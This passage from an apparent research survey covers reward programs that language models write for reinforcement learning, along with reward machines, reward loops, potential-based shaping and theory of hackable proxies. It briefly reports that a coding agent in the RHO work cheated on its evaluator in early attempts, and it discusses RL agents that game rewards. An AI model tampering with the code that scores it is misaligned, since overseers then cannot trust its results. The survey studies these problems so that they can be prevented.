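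*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for a robot moving through a crowd. It first tests each reward program without any training, on recordings of robots in 100 scenarios. Simple rules rank the recordings by success, then progress, then collision avoidance, and a program scores well if its rewards put them in a similar order. The programs then go through 16 rounds of revision with small, briefly trained policies. Only the last three rounds use full training, which comes to 24 full runs for eight programs.

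*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to play three roles. The Explorer tries unusual ideas, the Guardian makes cautious improvements to the best program, and the Evolver combines two good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best programs found so far. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second round and none in the last. In a task where a hand turns an object, Explorer programs scored 4.9 on average and Guardian programs 18.8, but the Explorer's scores varied the most.

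**Agents that analyse the whole history.** ARBO, a system from Li and colleagues, gives a language-model agent access to every past program, including the failures, along with scores, component curves and error messages. The agent searches these files with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes and decides what to try next. Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules waste information. In one tree search they logged, 79% of the programs never appeared in a later prompt. ARBO uses about 177,000 input tokens per program, compared with 3,900 for Eureka. It also needs a capable model, and one without step-by-step reasoning made almost no progress.

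ARBO's agent knows how the task metric works, but it can't run the evaluation or change the recorded results. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) also isolated the evaluator in *RHO*, after a coding agent cheated in early attempts. Their agent wrote robot control programs instead of rewards, but the risk is similar whenever an agent can access the code that scores it.

### The 2026 results

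Two of these papers compare several search systems under the same budget. Li and colleagues report success rates on ten two-handed tasks, with 128 programs per search. Chang and colleagues report a score on which the expert reward gets 1, using six Isaac tasks and 80 programs per search.

| System | Mean success rate, Li and colleagues | Mean normalised score, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
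| Eureka | 79.2% | 1.46 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 65.5% | 1.85 |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% | 2.15 |
| R* | 64.0% | not tested |
| ShinkaEvolve, a general program-search system | 74.1% | not tested |
| R²E | not tested | 2.49 |
| ARBO | 91.8% | not tested |

Each paper's own system comes first in its comparison, but the order of the older systems differs. Eureka beats both REvolve and RF-Agent in one comparison and loses to both in the other. Neither ranking should be treated as settled, because the papers used different tasks and language models, and Li and colleagues gave Eureka batches of 4 programs instead of the original 16.

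Li and colleagues' comparison reports the best success rate that each system reached during its search, with one random seed for training. Picking the highest of up to 128 noisy results makes every system look somewhat better than it is. Chang and colleagues retrained each winner with five seeds, which is more reliable.

Eureka's advantage over experts was also less consistent in these tests. When Chang and colleagues ran Eureka with the model Qwen3-Max, its rewards did worse than the expert ones on two of the six tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' crowd simulator, the success rate was 86.7% with a Eureka reward and 89.4% with a hand-written one.

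ARBO's lead was largest where success was hardest to reach. In a simulated power grid, agents trained on its reward kept the grid running for the full four weeks in more test scenarios than any other system's agents, and most systems' agents never did. In traffic-light control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the systems performed about the same.

EvoNav's results are the clearest sign that a reward can improve success rates while making other behavior worse. Its reward raised success from 89.4% to 93.2% and cut collisions from 7.9% to 4.5%. But the robot spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, up from 4.2% with the hand-written reward. Rewards from Eureka and another automated system, CARD, also pushed this figure above 7%. The rules in EvoNav's first stage do not account for such intrusions. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their system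 with a scene in which the hand-written reward leads to intrusions and theirs avoids them, the opposite of the average result.

None of the main experiments in the Eureka, EvoNav, R²E and ARBO papers measures how often agents game the rewards, or whether people can find flaws in the rewards by reading the code. Zhao and colleagues read their evolved rewards to identify common patterns, such as penalties that grow as the robot gets closer to a person, but they did not test how well other people understood the rewards from reading them.

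Chang and colleagues come closest to addressing gaming. Their prompts tell the Explorer and Guardian to avoid reward hacking, and one of their examples shows a plausible fix. The Explorer's reward for lifting a pot included a term that grew with upward speed without limit. Throwing the pot upwards at 3 metres per second would have earned 6 points per step from this term alone, while holding it perfectly still at the goal earned 5. The Guardian capped the speed that counts at 1 metre per second and lowered the term's weight, so the term could add at most 1.2 points per step. They say such changes prevent agents from exploiting the reward, but they don't report whether any agent had done so.

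Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARBO would miss some problems. Its agent reads only text, so if a robot gets a high score by moving unnaturally, nothing in the files will show it.

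## Reward machines generated from language

The reward programs described so far mostly score each step on its own. They measure where a gripper is or how fast an object turns, and keep no record of what they have already rewarded. This makes the key-dropping loop in DoorKey possible, because the program rewards the agent every time it picks up the key. A reward machine adds a small memory that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached, and rewards the agent for moving from one stage to another.

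### States, events and payments

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by a finite set of states U with a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a rule δᵤ that gives the next state, and a rule δᵣ that gives the reward. After each action, three things happen in order:

σ = L(s, a, s′)

u′ = δᵤ(u, σ)

r = δᵣ(u, σ)

Here s and s′ are the states of the environment before and after the action a. The *labelling function* L turns them into σ, the set of events that hold at that step, such as "the agent has the key". The machine then moves from its current state u to u′ and outputs the reward r.

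The same action can therefore earn different rewards at different times. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, stepping into an office earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already fetched coffee and nothing if it hasn't. To learn such a task, the policy needs both the machine's state and the agent's observations as inputs. A finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't base a reward on how many times the agent has visited a square if that number is unbounded.

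Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write this machine for DoorKey:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no key | agent has the key | u₁ | +0.2 |
| u₁: has the key | agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁: has the key | door is open | u₂ | +0.3 |
| u₂: door open | agent is at the goal | u₃ | +1.0 |

Anything else leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing.

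The agent can collect the door bonus only once, because opening the door earns a reward only in u₁ and no transition leads from u₂ back to u₁. It can collect the key bonus repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, but each drop subtracts the 0.2 that picking up the key adds, so repeating this gains nothing except a small amount due to discounting. Before discounting, no sequence of actions can earn more than 1.5.

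A badly placed loop brings the problem back in a machine printed in the same paper, for robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The machine adds 0.20 to the reward when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 when it grasps the object, and subtracts 0.40 when the gripper lets go. Letting go also returns the machine to its starting state, where being near the object is rewarded again. A robot that keeps grasping and releasing the object gains 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20 per cycle. After eight cycles, it has gained more than the 1.50 reward for finishing the task. The machine could avoid this by returning to the "near the object" state instead, or by subtracting 0.60 for letting go.

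Creus Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that a reward machine preserves the best policy for the original task if no loop has a positive total reward and finishing gives more reward than an agent could ever collect without finishing. They state that none of their machines has a loop with a positive total, but the printed Meta-World machine has one. They don't report any agent exploiting it.

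### ARM-FM

ARM-FM starts from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. One language model writes a machine and another criticises it, over several rounds. The critic's instructions ask it to look for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and reward amounts that would allow reward hacking. The writing model also produces the labelling function, as one short Python function per event:

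```
def has_key(env):
    return env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"
```

Each machine state also has an instruction in plain English, which the policy receives as a list of numbers. Similar instructions get similar numbers, so an agent that has learned to pick up a blue key in one task can reuse that skill in another.

On three MiniGrid tasks harder than DoorKey, agents trained with these reward machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while agents without them made no progress, even with a bonus for exploring. In a Minecraft-like world, the reward machine guided agents through gathering wood, stone and iron, and then mining a diamond. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

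People had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of tasks. The first machine for a task called UnlockPickup had no transition for dropping the key, so after a drop it would have continued as if the agent still held the key. Another machine gave rewards too rarely to guide the agent. In Meta-World, the rewards led robots to grasp an object without moving it to its goal, so a person rescaled the rewards. If the printed machine is the rescaled one, the loop that lets the agent gain reward remained even after that person adjusted the numbers.

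Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe their machines as interpretable and easy to modify. The corrections support the claim that the machines are easy to modify, since a sentence of advice fixed two of the three. But the corrections are weak evidence that people can find a machine's flaws by reading it, because the Meta-World problem showed up in the robots' behaviour and the paper doesn't explain how people found the other two.

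### LARL-RM

In ARM-FM, the reward machine that the language model generates becomes part of the reward. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the environment already gives rewards according to a hidden reward machine. Its algorithm, LARL-RM, has to reconstruct that machine while the agent learns, and uses the language model only for hints.

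For a driving task, researchers told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert in American traffic rules and list the steps for turning right at an intersection. Further prompts turn such steps into an automaton with events like a green light or a pedestrian. The automaton only separates sequences of events that might earn a reward from sequences that can't, and doesn't assign rewards itself.

The algorithm then repeats four steps:

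1. The agent acts, using the current guess at the hidden machine, and the algorithm records the events and rewards as a *trace*.
2. If the rewards differ from what the guess predicts, the algorithm stores the trace.
3. If a stored trace earned a reward that the automaton had ruled out, the algorithm drops the automaton. It adds the trace to the prompt and asks for a new automaton, up to a fixed number of times.
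4. A constraint solver searches for a machine that reproduces every stored trace and fits any remaining automaton. It tries machines with one state, then two, and so on, and stops at the first that works.

An automaton counts as compatible with the hidden machine if it accepts every sequence that ends in a positive reward. This requirement is weak, since an automaton that accepts every sequence is always compatible but provides no help.

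Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually learns a machine equivalent to the hidden one and a policy that is optimal for it. The proof treats the language model as an adversary, so the result holds however bad its suggestions are. Each episode must be able to last at least

m = max{2|M|(|A| + 1)n, |M|(|A| + 1)²}

steps, where |M| is the size of the environment, |A| is the size of the hidden machine and n is the size of the largest suggested automaton. With 100 environment states, a hidden machine of 4 states and an automaton of 5, this comes to 5,000 steps.

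The theorems don't guarantee fast learning. The proof assumes that the agent tries every possible trajectory infinitely often. It also assumes that the labels are correct, which *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) criticises as unrealistic because robot sensors are rarely perfect. The theorems also don't show that the hidden reward is good. If the hidden machine contained the Meta-World loop, LARL-RM would reconstruct the loop and train the agent to exploit it.

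The experiments covered two small driving tasks, with five runs each, and the hints sped up learning by about 30%. In one task, GPT-3.5 wrongly required the car to pass through a particular intersection, when only the destination mattered. The algorithm found a trace that contradicted this requirement and obtained a corrected automaton. Without such corrections, a wrong automaton could slow learning.

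### RM-VLM

The labelling functions in ARM-FM read the simulator's internal data, which a real robot doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, such as whether the drawer is open in frames from a recording.

The system first has a language model read all the tasks for an environment and write one shared list of events, which the paper calls propositions. For each task, the model writes a separate small machine for every goal that the agent can pursue independently, and software combines them. For "open both the drawer and the window", one machine tracks the drawer and the other tracks the window. The combined machine has a state for each pair of stages, one from each small machine, so it handles either order without the language model having to write both.

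Parac and colleagues compared the generated machines with expert-written ones, using 12 tasks and ten attempts at each:

| What the language model had to write | Equivalent to the expert's machine |
|---|---|
| Small machines, using the expert's events | 120 of 120 |
| Small machines, using its own events | 114 of 120 |
| One machine for the whole task, using the expert's events | 87 of 120 |

The six failures with generated events were malformed machines, such as ones in which two transitions could apply at once. When the model had to write a single machine, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders.

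These results are strong, but the prompts included a lot of help, such as hand-written facts about each environment and detailed advice on matters like when to add transitions for lost progress. The comparison also checked only which sequences of events complete a task, not the reward for each transition. The language model had little room for error in those rewards because the prompt set them in advance: 1 for finishing, −1 for undoing a finished task and 0 for most other transitions. A formula supplies the intermediate rewards in potential-based form, so the language model doesn't have to balance bonuses against penalties as it does in ARM-FM.

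The labels were less reliable than the machines. In a simple grid world, 99.6% were correct. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, accuracy varied widely between events:

| Event | Frames where it holds | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window open | 36.1% | 59.0% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |

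The window is open in only 36.1% of frames, so always answering "not open" would be right 63.9% of the time, more often than the vision model.

A wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state and leave it there. When Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels in one grid-world task, the machine ended up in the wrong state in 46% of episodes. RM-VLM therefore tracks the probability of each machine state. It updates these probabilities using the error rate of each label and facts about the environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The reward for each step is the change in the expected cumulative reward.

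When the robot had to open both the drawer and the window, it succeeded 59% of the time if the system treated every label as correct. Using probabilities raised this to 98%, the same as with true labels. When the robot had to close and lock both, probabilities raised the success rate from 16% to 53%, still far below the 97% with true labels. A different training algorithm reached 92% on the closing task using the vision model's labels, so a policy can sometimes succeed despite poor labels. Experts wrote the reward machines used to train all of these policies, so the experiments tested writing a machine and learning from one only separately.

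### What software can check

Because a reward machine is a small graph, ordinary software can check some of its properties exactly. For instance, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find any loop with a positive total. ARM-FM instead asks a language model to look for such problems, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work. Simple checks on the machines printed in their paper give the following results:

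| Property to check | Result |
|---|---|
| The list of states is complete | The machine for the Minecraft-like world uses a state missing from its list |
| Every reward belongs to an existing transition | Three of that machine's four rewards do not |
| The machine can reach every state | No problems |
| Only one transition can apply at a time | In the Meta-World machine, being near the object and grasping it can both apply at the start |
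| No loop has a positive total | The Meta-World machine has one worth 0.20 per lap |

As printed, the reward machine for the Minecraft-like world gives a reward only for wood. This is probably an error in the printing, since the agents learned the whole sequence.

A reward machine can correctly contain a loop that gives a reward on every pass. One RM-VLM task tells the agent to visit three triangles repeatedly, so its machine should reward every round. Software can find such loops, but a person has to decide whether they should give rewards.

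Other flaws depend on facts that the graph doesn't contain, such as the floor plan. ARM-FM's machine for a task called UnlockToUnlock finishes when the agent either enters the goal room, for 0.3 points, or picks up a ball, for 1 point. Both transitions look possible on the graph. But if the ball is inside the goal room, the agent has to enter first, so the machine finishes before the agent can pick up the ball.

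### When the label is true but the event hasn't happened

An agent can also exploit the labels. In another ARM-FM task, a ball blocks a door and the agent has to move it. The machine gives a reward of 0.2 as soon as the agent is holding the ball, and moves on to the next stage. An agent could pick up the ball, put it back in front of the door and keep the reward.

The label for entering the goal room in UnlockToUnlock has a similar weakness. Its code tests whether the agent is in one of the five leftmost columns of the grid, so it works only if the goal room is there. The machine contains just the name `entered_goal_room`, so a reader has to check the labelling code too.

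One-way transitions limit the damage from a false label, because it can trigger each bonus only once. They don't help when the false label marks the task as finished.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed how agents can exploit label errors. A simulated robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it couldn't reliably tell gold from a less valuable mineral. One method for tracking the reward machine's state treated every dig as new evidence. Suppose the robot gives a worthless square a 60% chance of containing gold. After three digs there, this method puts the chance that it has found gold at 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, even though every dig in a square gives the same result. Agents trained with this method usually dug in the same square repeatedly.

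The true labels still determined the reward in this experiment, so the agents got no reward for the digging and performed poorly. The same behavior could be rewarded in a system like RM-VLM, where the reward depends on the noisy labels.

The same paper describes a car that must not drive through a red light but can't see the light while reversing. If the light is usually green, a system that always assumes the most likely colour will record no violation. The car then has an incentive to reverse through the intersection instead of waiting for a green light.

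In a follow-up paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that the errors are correlated, so asking a model about the same situation again tends to repeat its mistake. The 2022 paper's solution was to train a network to predict the machine's state from everything the agent has observed. In two simulated environments, this worked about as well as giving the agent the true state, but training the network requires the true states.

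Parac and colleagues' robot policies had little opportunity to discover and exploit labelling errors because they learned from recordings instead of by trial and error. The only agents that explored did so in the grid world, where the labels were almost perfect. Parac and colleagues did not test how often agents would exploit a vision model's mistakes if they could explore freely in a harder environment.

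## What theory says about finding flaws by reading reward code

Researchers disagree about whether reward code is interpretable. Ma and colleagues call Eureka's programs "white-box". *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also says that when a language model writes the reward as a Python program, the logic is transparent and a person can inspect or debug it. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) credits Eureka with finding useful rewards but says it "lacks interpretability and compositional structure".

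Each of these papers makes its point in a sentence or two, without evidence from readers, and their points seem to differ. Cai and colleagues mean that a person can follow the code. Memery and Subr want rewards built from named events. Their system first learns small programs that detect patterns in a physics simulation, such as a bounce, and labels each program in plain English. A language model then writes rewards in a restricted language that can refer to those labels. These rewards may be easier to read, but each label in the final library stands for a weighted sum of detectors that an automated search produced. Someone who wants to know exactly what counts as a bounce has to read the detectors too.

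Zhang and colleagues warn that a program can be precise and still misaligned. This raises a separate problem, because a reader may understand every line of a reward function and still not know which behaviour receives the highest reward.

### What a bonus of 0.02 is worth

Consider the DoorKey program that pays 0.02 for every step forward, whose agent walked in circles. The bonus looks tiny next to a final reward of up to 1, but the agent can collect it again and again. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which Wang and colleagues used, walking forward forever is worth

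0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

The running total passes 1 after 69 steps. Walking in a loop also requires turns, which earn nothing, so 2.0 is an upper limit. An agent that repeatedly takes three steps and then turns collects about 1.5.

Would it still be better to finish the task? Let C be the value of circling forever, R the final reward and k the number of steps to the goal. Suppose the agent earns bonuses at the same rate on the way to the goal as it does while circling. Finishing is then better if

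C(1 − γᵏ) + γᵏ⁻¹R > C

which simplifies to R > γC. The distance to the goal drops out. If C is 1.5, the final reward would have to exceed about 1.49, so circling is better even when the agent is one step from the goal. A time limit changes this only near the end of an episode, when few bonuses remain.

The same formula gives a safe size for the bonus. If the final reward is 0.9, a bonus that the agent can earn at every step must stay below about 0.009. DoorKey's final reward drops to 0.1 for an agent that arrives on its last allowed step, which lowers the limit to about 0.001.

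A reader can't do this calculation from the reward code alone, because γ is a training setting that engineers usually keep elsewhere. The same bonus is worth at most 0.2 in total at γ = 0.9, where finishing is nearly always better, but up to 20 at γ = 0.999.

Giving a bonus only once per episode removes the loop. Wang and colleagues make this possible by giving each program a small memory that lasts for one episode. But they point out that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Suppose collecting a bonus of 0.2 adds five steps to the route. At γ = 0.99, delaying a final reward of 0.9 by five steps reduces its value by only about 0.04, so the agent gets a higher return by taking the detour.

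### Potential-based shaping

Loops like this were known long before language models wrote rewards. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and a shaping bonus adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward therefore gives +2 and a move back gives −1, so an agent gains 1 per round trip. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

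Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides present, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the normal task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this adds to the return, write out the discounted shaping rewards for the first three steps:

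[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Every potential in the middle cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians call it a telescoping sum. After T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also shows, only two terms remain:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

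The agent can't change its starting state s₀. If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can make that term zero by setting Φ to 0 in every final state. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the agent can't increase its return from shaping by going in circles.

DoorKey's key-dropping loop disappears under this rule. Suppose Φ is 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key, 0.5 once the door is open, and 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

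| Step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 | 0.198 |
| Walk with the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 | −0.002 |
| Drop the key | 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Open the door | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.295 |
| Reach the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |

Picking up the key and dropping it on the next step earns 0.198 − 0.99 × 0.2, which is exactly 0. The negative value in the last row only cancels the bonuses that the agent received along the way, so it isn't a penalty for success. The agent still gets the task's own reward for reaching the goal.

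Negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, can also look suspicious. Wiewiora (2003) writes that under potential-based shaping no cycle of states brings a net benefit. With negative potentials and γ below 1, the shaping rewards within one loop can add up to slightly more than zero. But the loop also delays later shaping rewards, which exactly cancels the gain.

The theorem by Ng and colleagues states that potential-based shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged in any environment. The proof Klassen presents uses Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as well as possible. Shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from this value for every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to every policy's values, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, as *Partial Identifiability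 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore has to know something about the environment to be sure it is safe.

Reading is a good way to check whether reward code has the potential-based form. The reader has to confirm that the program applies the same function Φ to both states, uses the same γ as the training algorithm, and sets Φ to 0 at the end of the episode. The last condition is easy to miss when an episode runs out of time. If an agent stalls behind DoorKey's open door and the episode ends after 100 steps, a program that doesn't set Φ to 0 leaves the agent with a reward of about 0.18 for an unfinished task.

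Few of the programs that language models write qualify for this guarantee. Wang and colleagues say that theirs do not follow the potential-based form. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points to a more basic obstacle. The theorem covers a bonus added to a task reward, but generated programs often replace the task reward altogether, which leaves no original reward in the training signal for the theorem to apply to. RM-VLM comes closest because it takes its intermediate rewards from a potential-based formula.

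Even a perfect potential-based bonus preserves any flaw in the original reward. If the boat race's score favours circling in a lagoon, the shaped version favours it too.

### What a reader can find

Potential-based shaping rules out one kind of mistake. For other programs, a reader can still look for four common flaws, all of which have appeared in systems or examples described above:

| Flaw | Question to ask | Example |
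|---|---|---|
| Repeatable bonus | Can the agent earn this again without giving anything back? | Picking up and dropping the key in DoorKey |
| Mismatched scales | How much can each term pay over a whole episode? | A cabinet reward with one term near 2,400 and two that never exceed 1 |
| Wrong variable or sign | Does the term rise when the behaviour gets better? | A "penalty" for spinning that shrinks as the object spins faster |
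| Missing success term | Does the code cover every part of the instruction? | The second block in PushBlock |

A bonus b that the agent can collect once every n steps has a total discounted value of b ÷ (1 − γⁿ), so comparing the raw numbers in the code is often misleading. For example, at γ = 0.99, a closeness term of at most 1 per step is worth up to 100 if the agent stays close forever. If success gives a bonus of 10 and ends the episode, the agent does better by hovering near the object.

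Wang and colleagues audited the first programs their language model wrote and found two recurring failures. In one, which they call reward flooding, the agent accumulates shaping rewards without completing the task. The other is misunderstanding the environment's variables or interface. A reader could in principle spot both in the code, but would also need the environment's documentation to spot the second.

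Finding a flaw doesn't reveal how much harm it will do, and some of Eureka's best rewards contained clear errors.

### What the code leaves open

A loop in the reward matters only if the agent can complete it in the environment. That can depend on things outside the scoring rule, as it did in the boat race.

The simulator may also allow behaviour that nobody expected. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, that learned to move in cartwheels and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The paper also cites a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design a circuit that produced its own oscillating signal, but the resulting circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. A line of code that rewards speed or an oscillating signal can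 be correct and still lead to results like these.

Omitted concerns are harder to notice than incorrect lines. A reader can compare the code with the instruction, but people leave a lot out of instructions. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a cup doesn't add that it shouldn't knock over the vase. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about rewards that cover only some of the things a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, including that each further gain in one area requires larger losses in others, optimising such a reward can make the person's true reward arbitrarily low.

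The code also doesn't show which of several high-reward behaviours training will find first. An agent may discover the one with the highest reward late or never. In a 2022 study summarised by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for several environments, and training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the intended reward first rose along with the imperfect one and then suddenly collapsed. The reward function did not change, so the timing of the collapse came from the learning process.

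### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could find a reward that is safe no matter which policies the agent tries on the way. They call the reward used in training the *proxy* and the one the designer really cares about the *true reward*. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

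J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are *unhackable*. They are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. Such a reward can't mislead the agent or teach it anything.

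Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Ignoring one room never reverses a preference |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic alone over the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
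| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours attic and bedroom (2.5) over the kitchen alone (3) |

The last two rows have the same proxy, and whether it is safe depends on numbers that appear only in the true reward. If the designer never wrote those numbers down, a reader has nothing to compare the code with.

The table covers only policies that always clean a given room or never do. If the robot can choose at random, even the first proxy fails. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Its proxy return and true return are both 0.5. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. Its proxy return is 0.4 and its true return is 1.4. The second policy is therefore better under the true reward but ranks lower under the proxy.

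The main theorem shows that, in general, if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, any two non-trivial reward functions are either hackable or equivalent. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, after discounting. When two reward functions rank some policies differently, a small change in behaviour can raise one return and lower the other.

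Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds among policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails only for much smaller sets of policies. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. But PPO, which trained most of the policies described so far, adjusts the probabilities of actions, so it searches the larger set of stochastic policies.

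Potential-based shaping passes the test because it preserves the ranking of policies. A typical generated reward, with a distance term, a speed penalty and a success bonus, almost certainly fails it. The theorem applies even when people can read the code, so a reader who finds no flaw hasn't shown that the reward is unhackable. They may have missed one. The same applies to Eureka's task metric if it leaves out something the designer cares about.

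This is less serious for reward code than it sounds, because a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues stress. They call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies even if training would never produce them, and it treats both directions alike, although some cases are harmless. For instance, a dishwashing robot's reward ignores the benefits of solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to stumble on a solution while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions ignore small losses or account for how likely training is to reach a given policy. In the meantime, they recommend testing a trained policy before deploying it.

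Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more forgiving definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows it. Reward hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

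In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commute times. The two are correlated under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for speed gets a lower true reward than human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that, under its theorem's conditions, the rewards its method produces are not hackable in this sense.

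This standard is much closer to what engineers want to know, but they can't tell whether a reward function meets it by reading the code. They need data from the reference policy to measure the correlation, and they need training to find the best policy for the proxy. Measuring the correlation is easier when the reward is a program, because engineers can run it on recordings they already have. Stopping there is dangerous, though, because in the traffic example the correlation held only until an agent started optimising the proxy.

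### A correct reward can train the wrong goal

Even if a reader correctly confirms that the reward function captures the task, the agent may learn to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that worked well in training but leads to bad results in new situations. Specification gaming, by contrast, requires a flaw in the specification.

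*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, getting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end and kept doing so when the coin was no longer there. The reward code for this task could be a single line, and a reader would be right to approve it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives another example, in which an agent collects keys to open boxes but is rewarded only for opening the boxes. In training, there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

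This failure differs from an ordinary lapse because the agent is still skilled. An agent that bumps into walls in a new maze can no longer navigate well, and better training or planning may help. The key-collecting agent still navigates well, so better planning could just make it collect useless keys faster.

The usual warning sign of gaming, a high reward with a low score on the task metric, doesn't appear during training. The coin agent scores well on both until someone moves the coin. Eureka's search would have no basis for rejecting the coin agent's reward, because it scores each policy on the task metric in the environment where that policy was trained. If the green square in DoorKey were always in the same corner, a policy could likewise learn to head for that corner and ignore the square.

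To detect this, researchers have to change the things that went together in training, for example by placing the coin halfway through the level. The reward code can help them choose what to change. If it gives a reward only for touching the coin, then the coin's position, the shape of the level and the background should not affect the agent's goal, and each is worth varying. If the agent then runs past the coin, a person can read the code to check that the reward still depends on the coin alone, and look for the cause in the policy.

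That diagnosis is harder when the reward is slightly wrong and the agent also generalises from it in an unintended way, a combination that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes as entirely possible. Correcting the faulty line and retraining would fix the reward but could leave the unintended generalisation in place.

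## Training experiments: how often generated rewards are gamed

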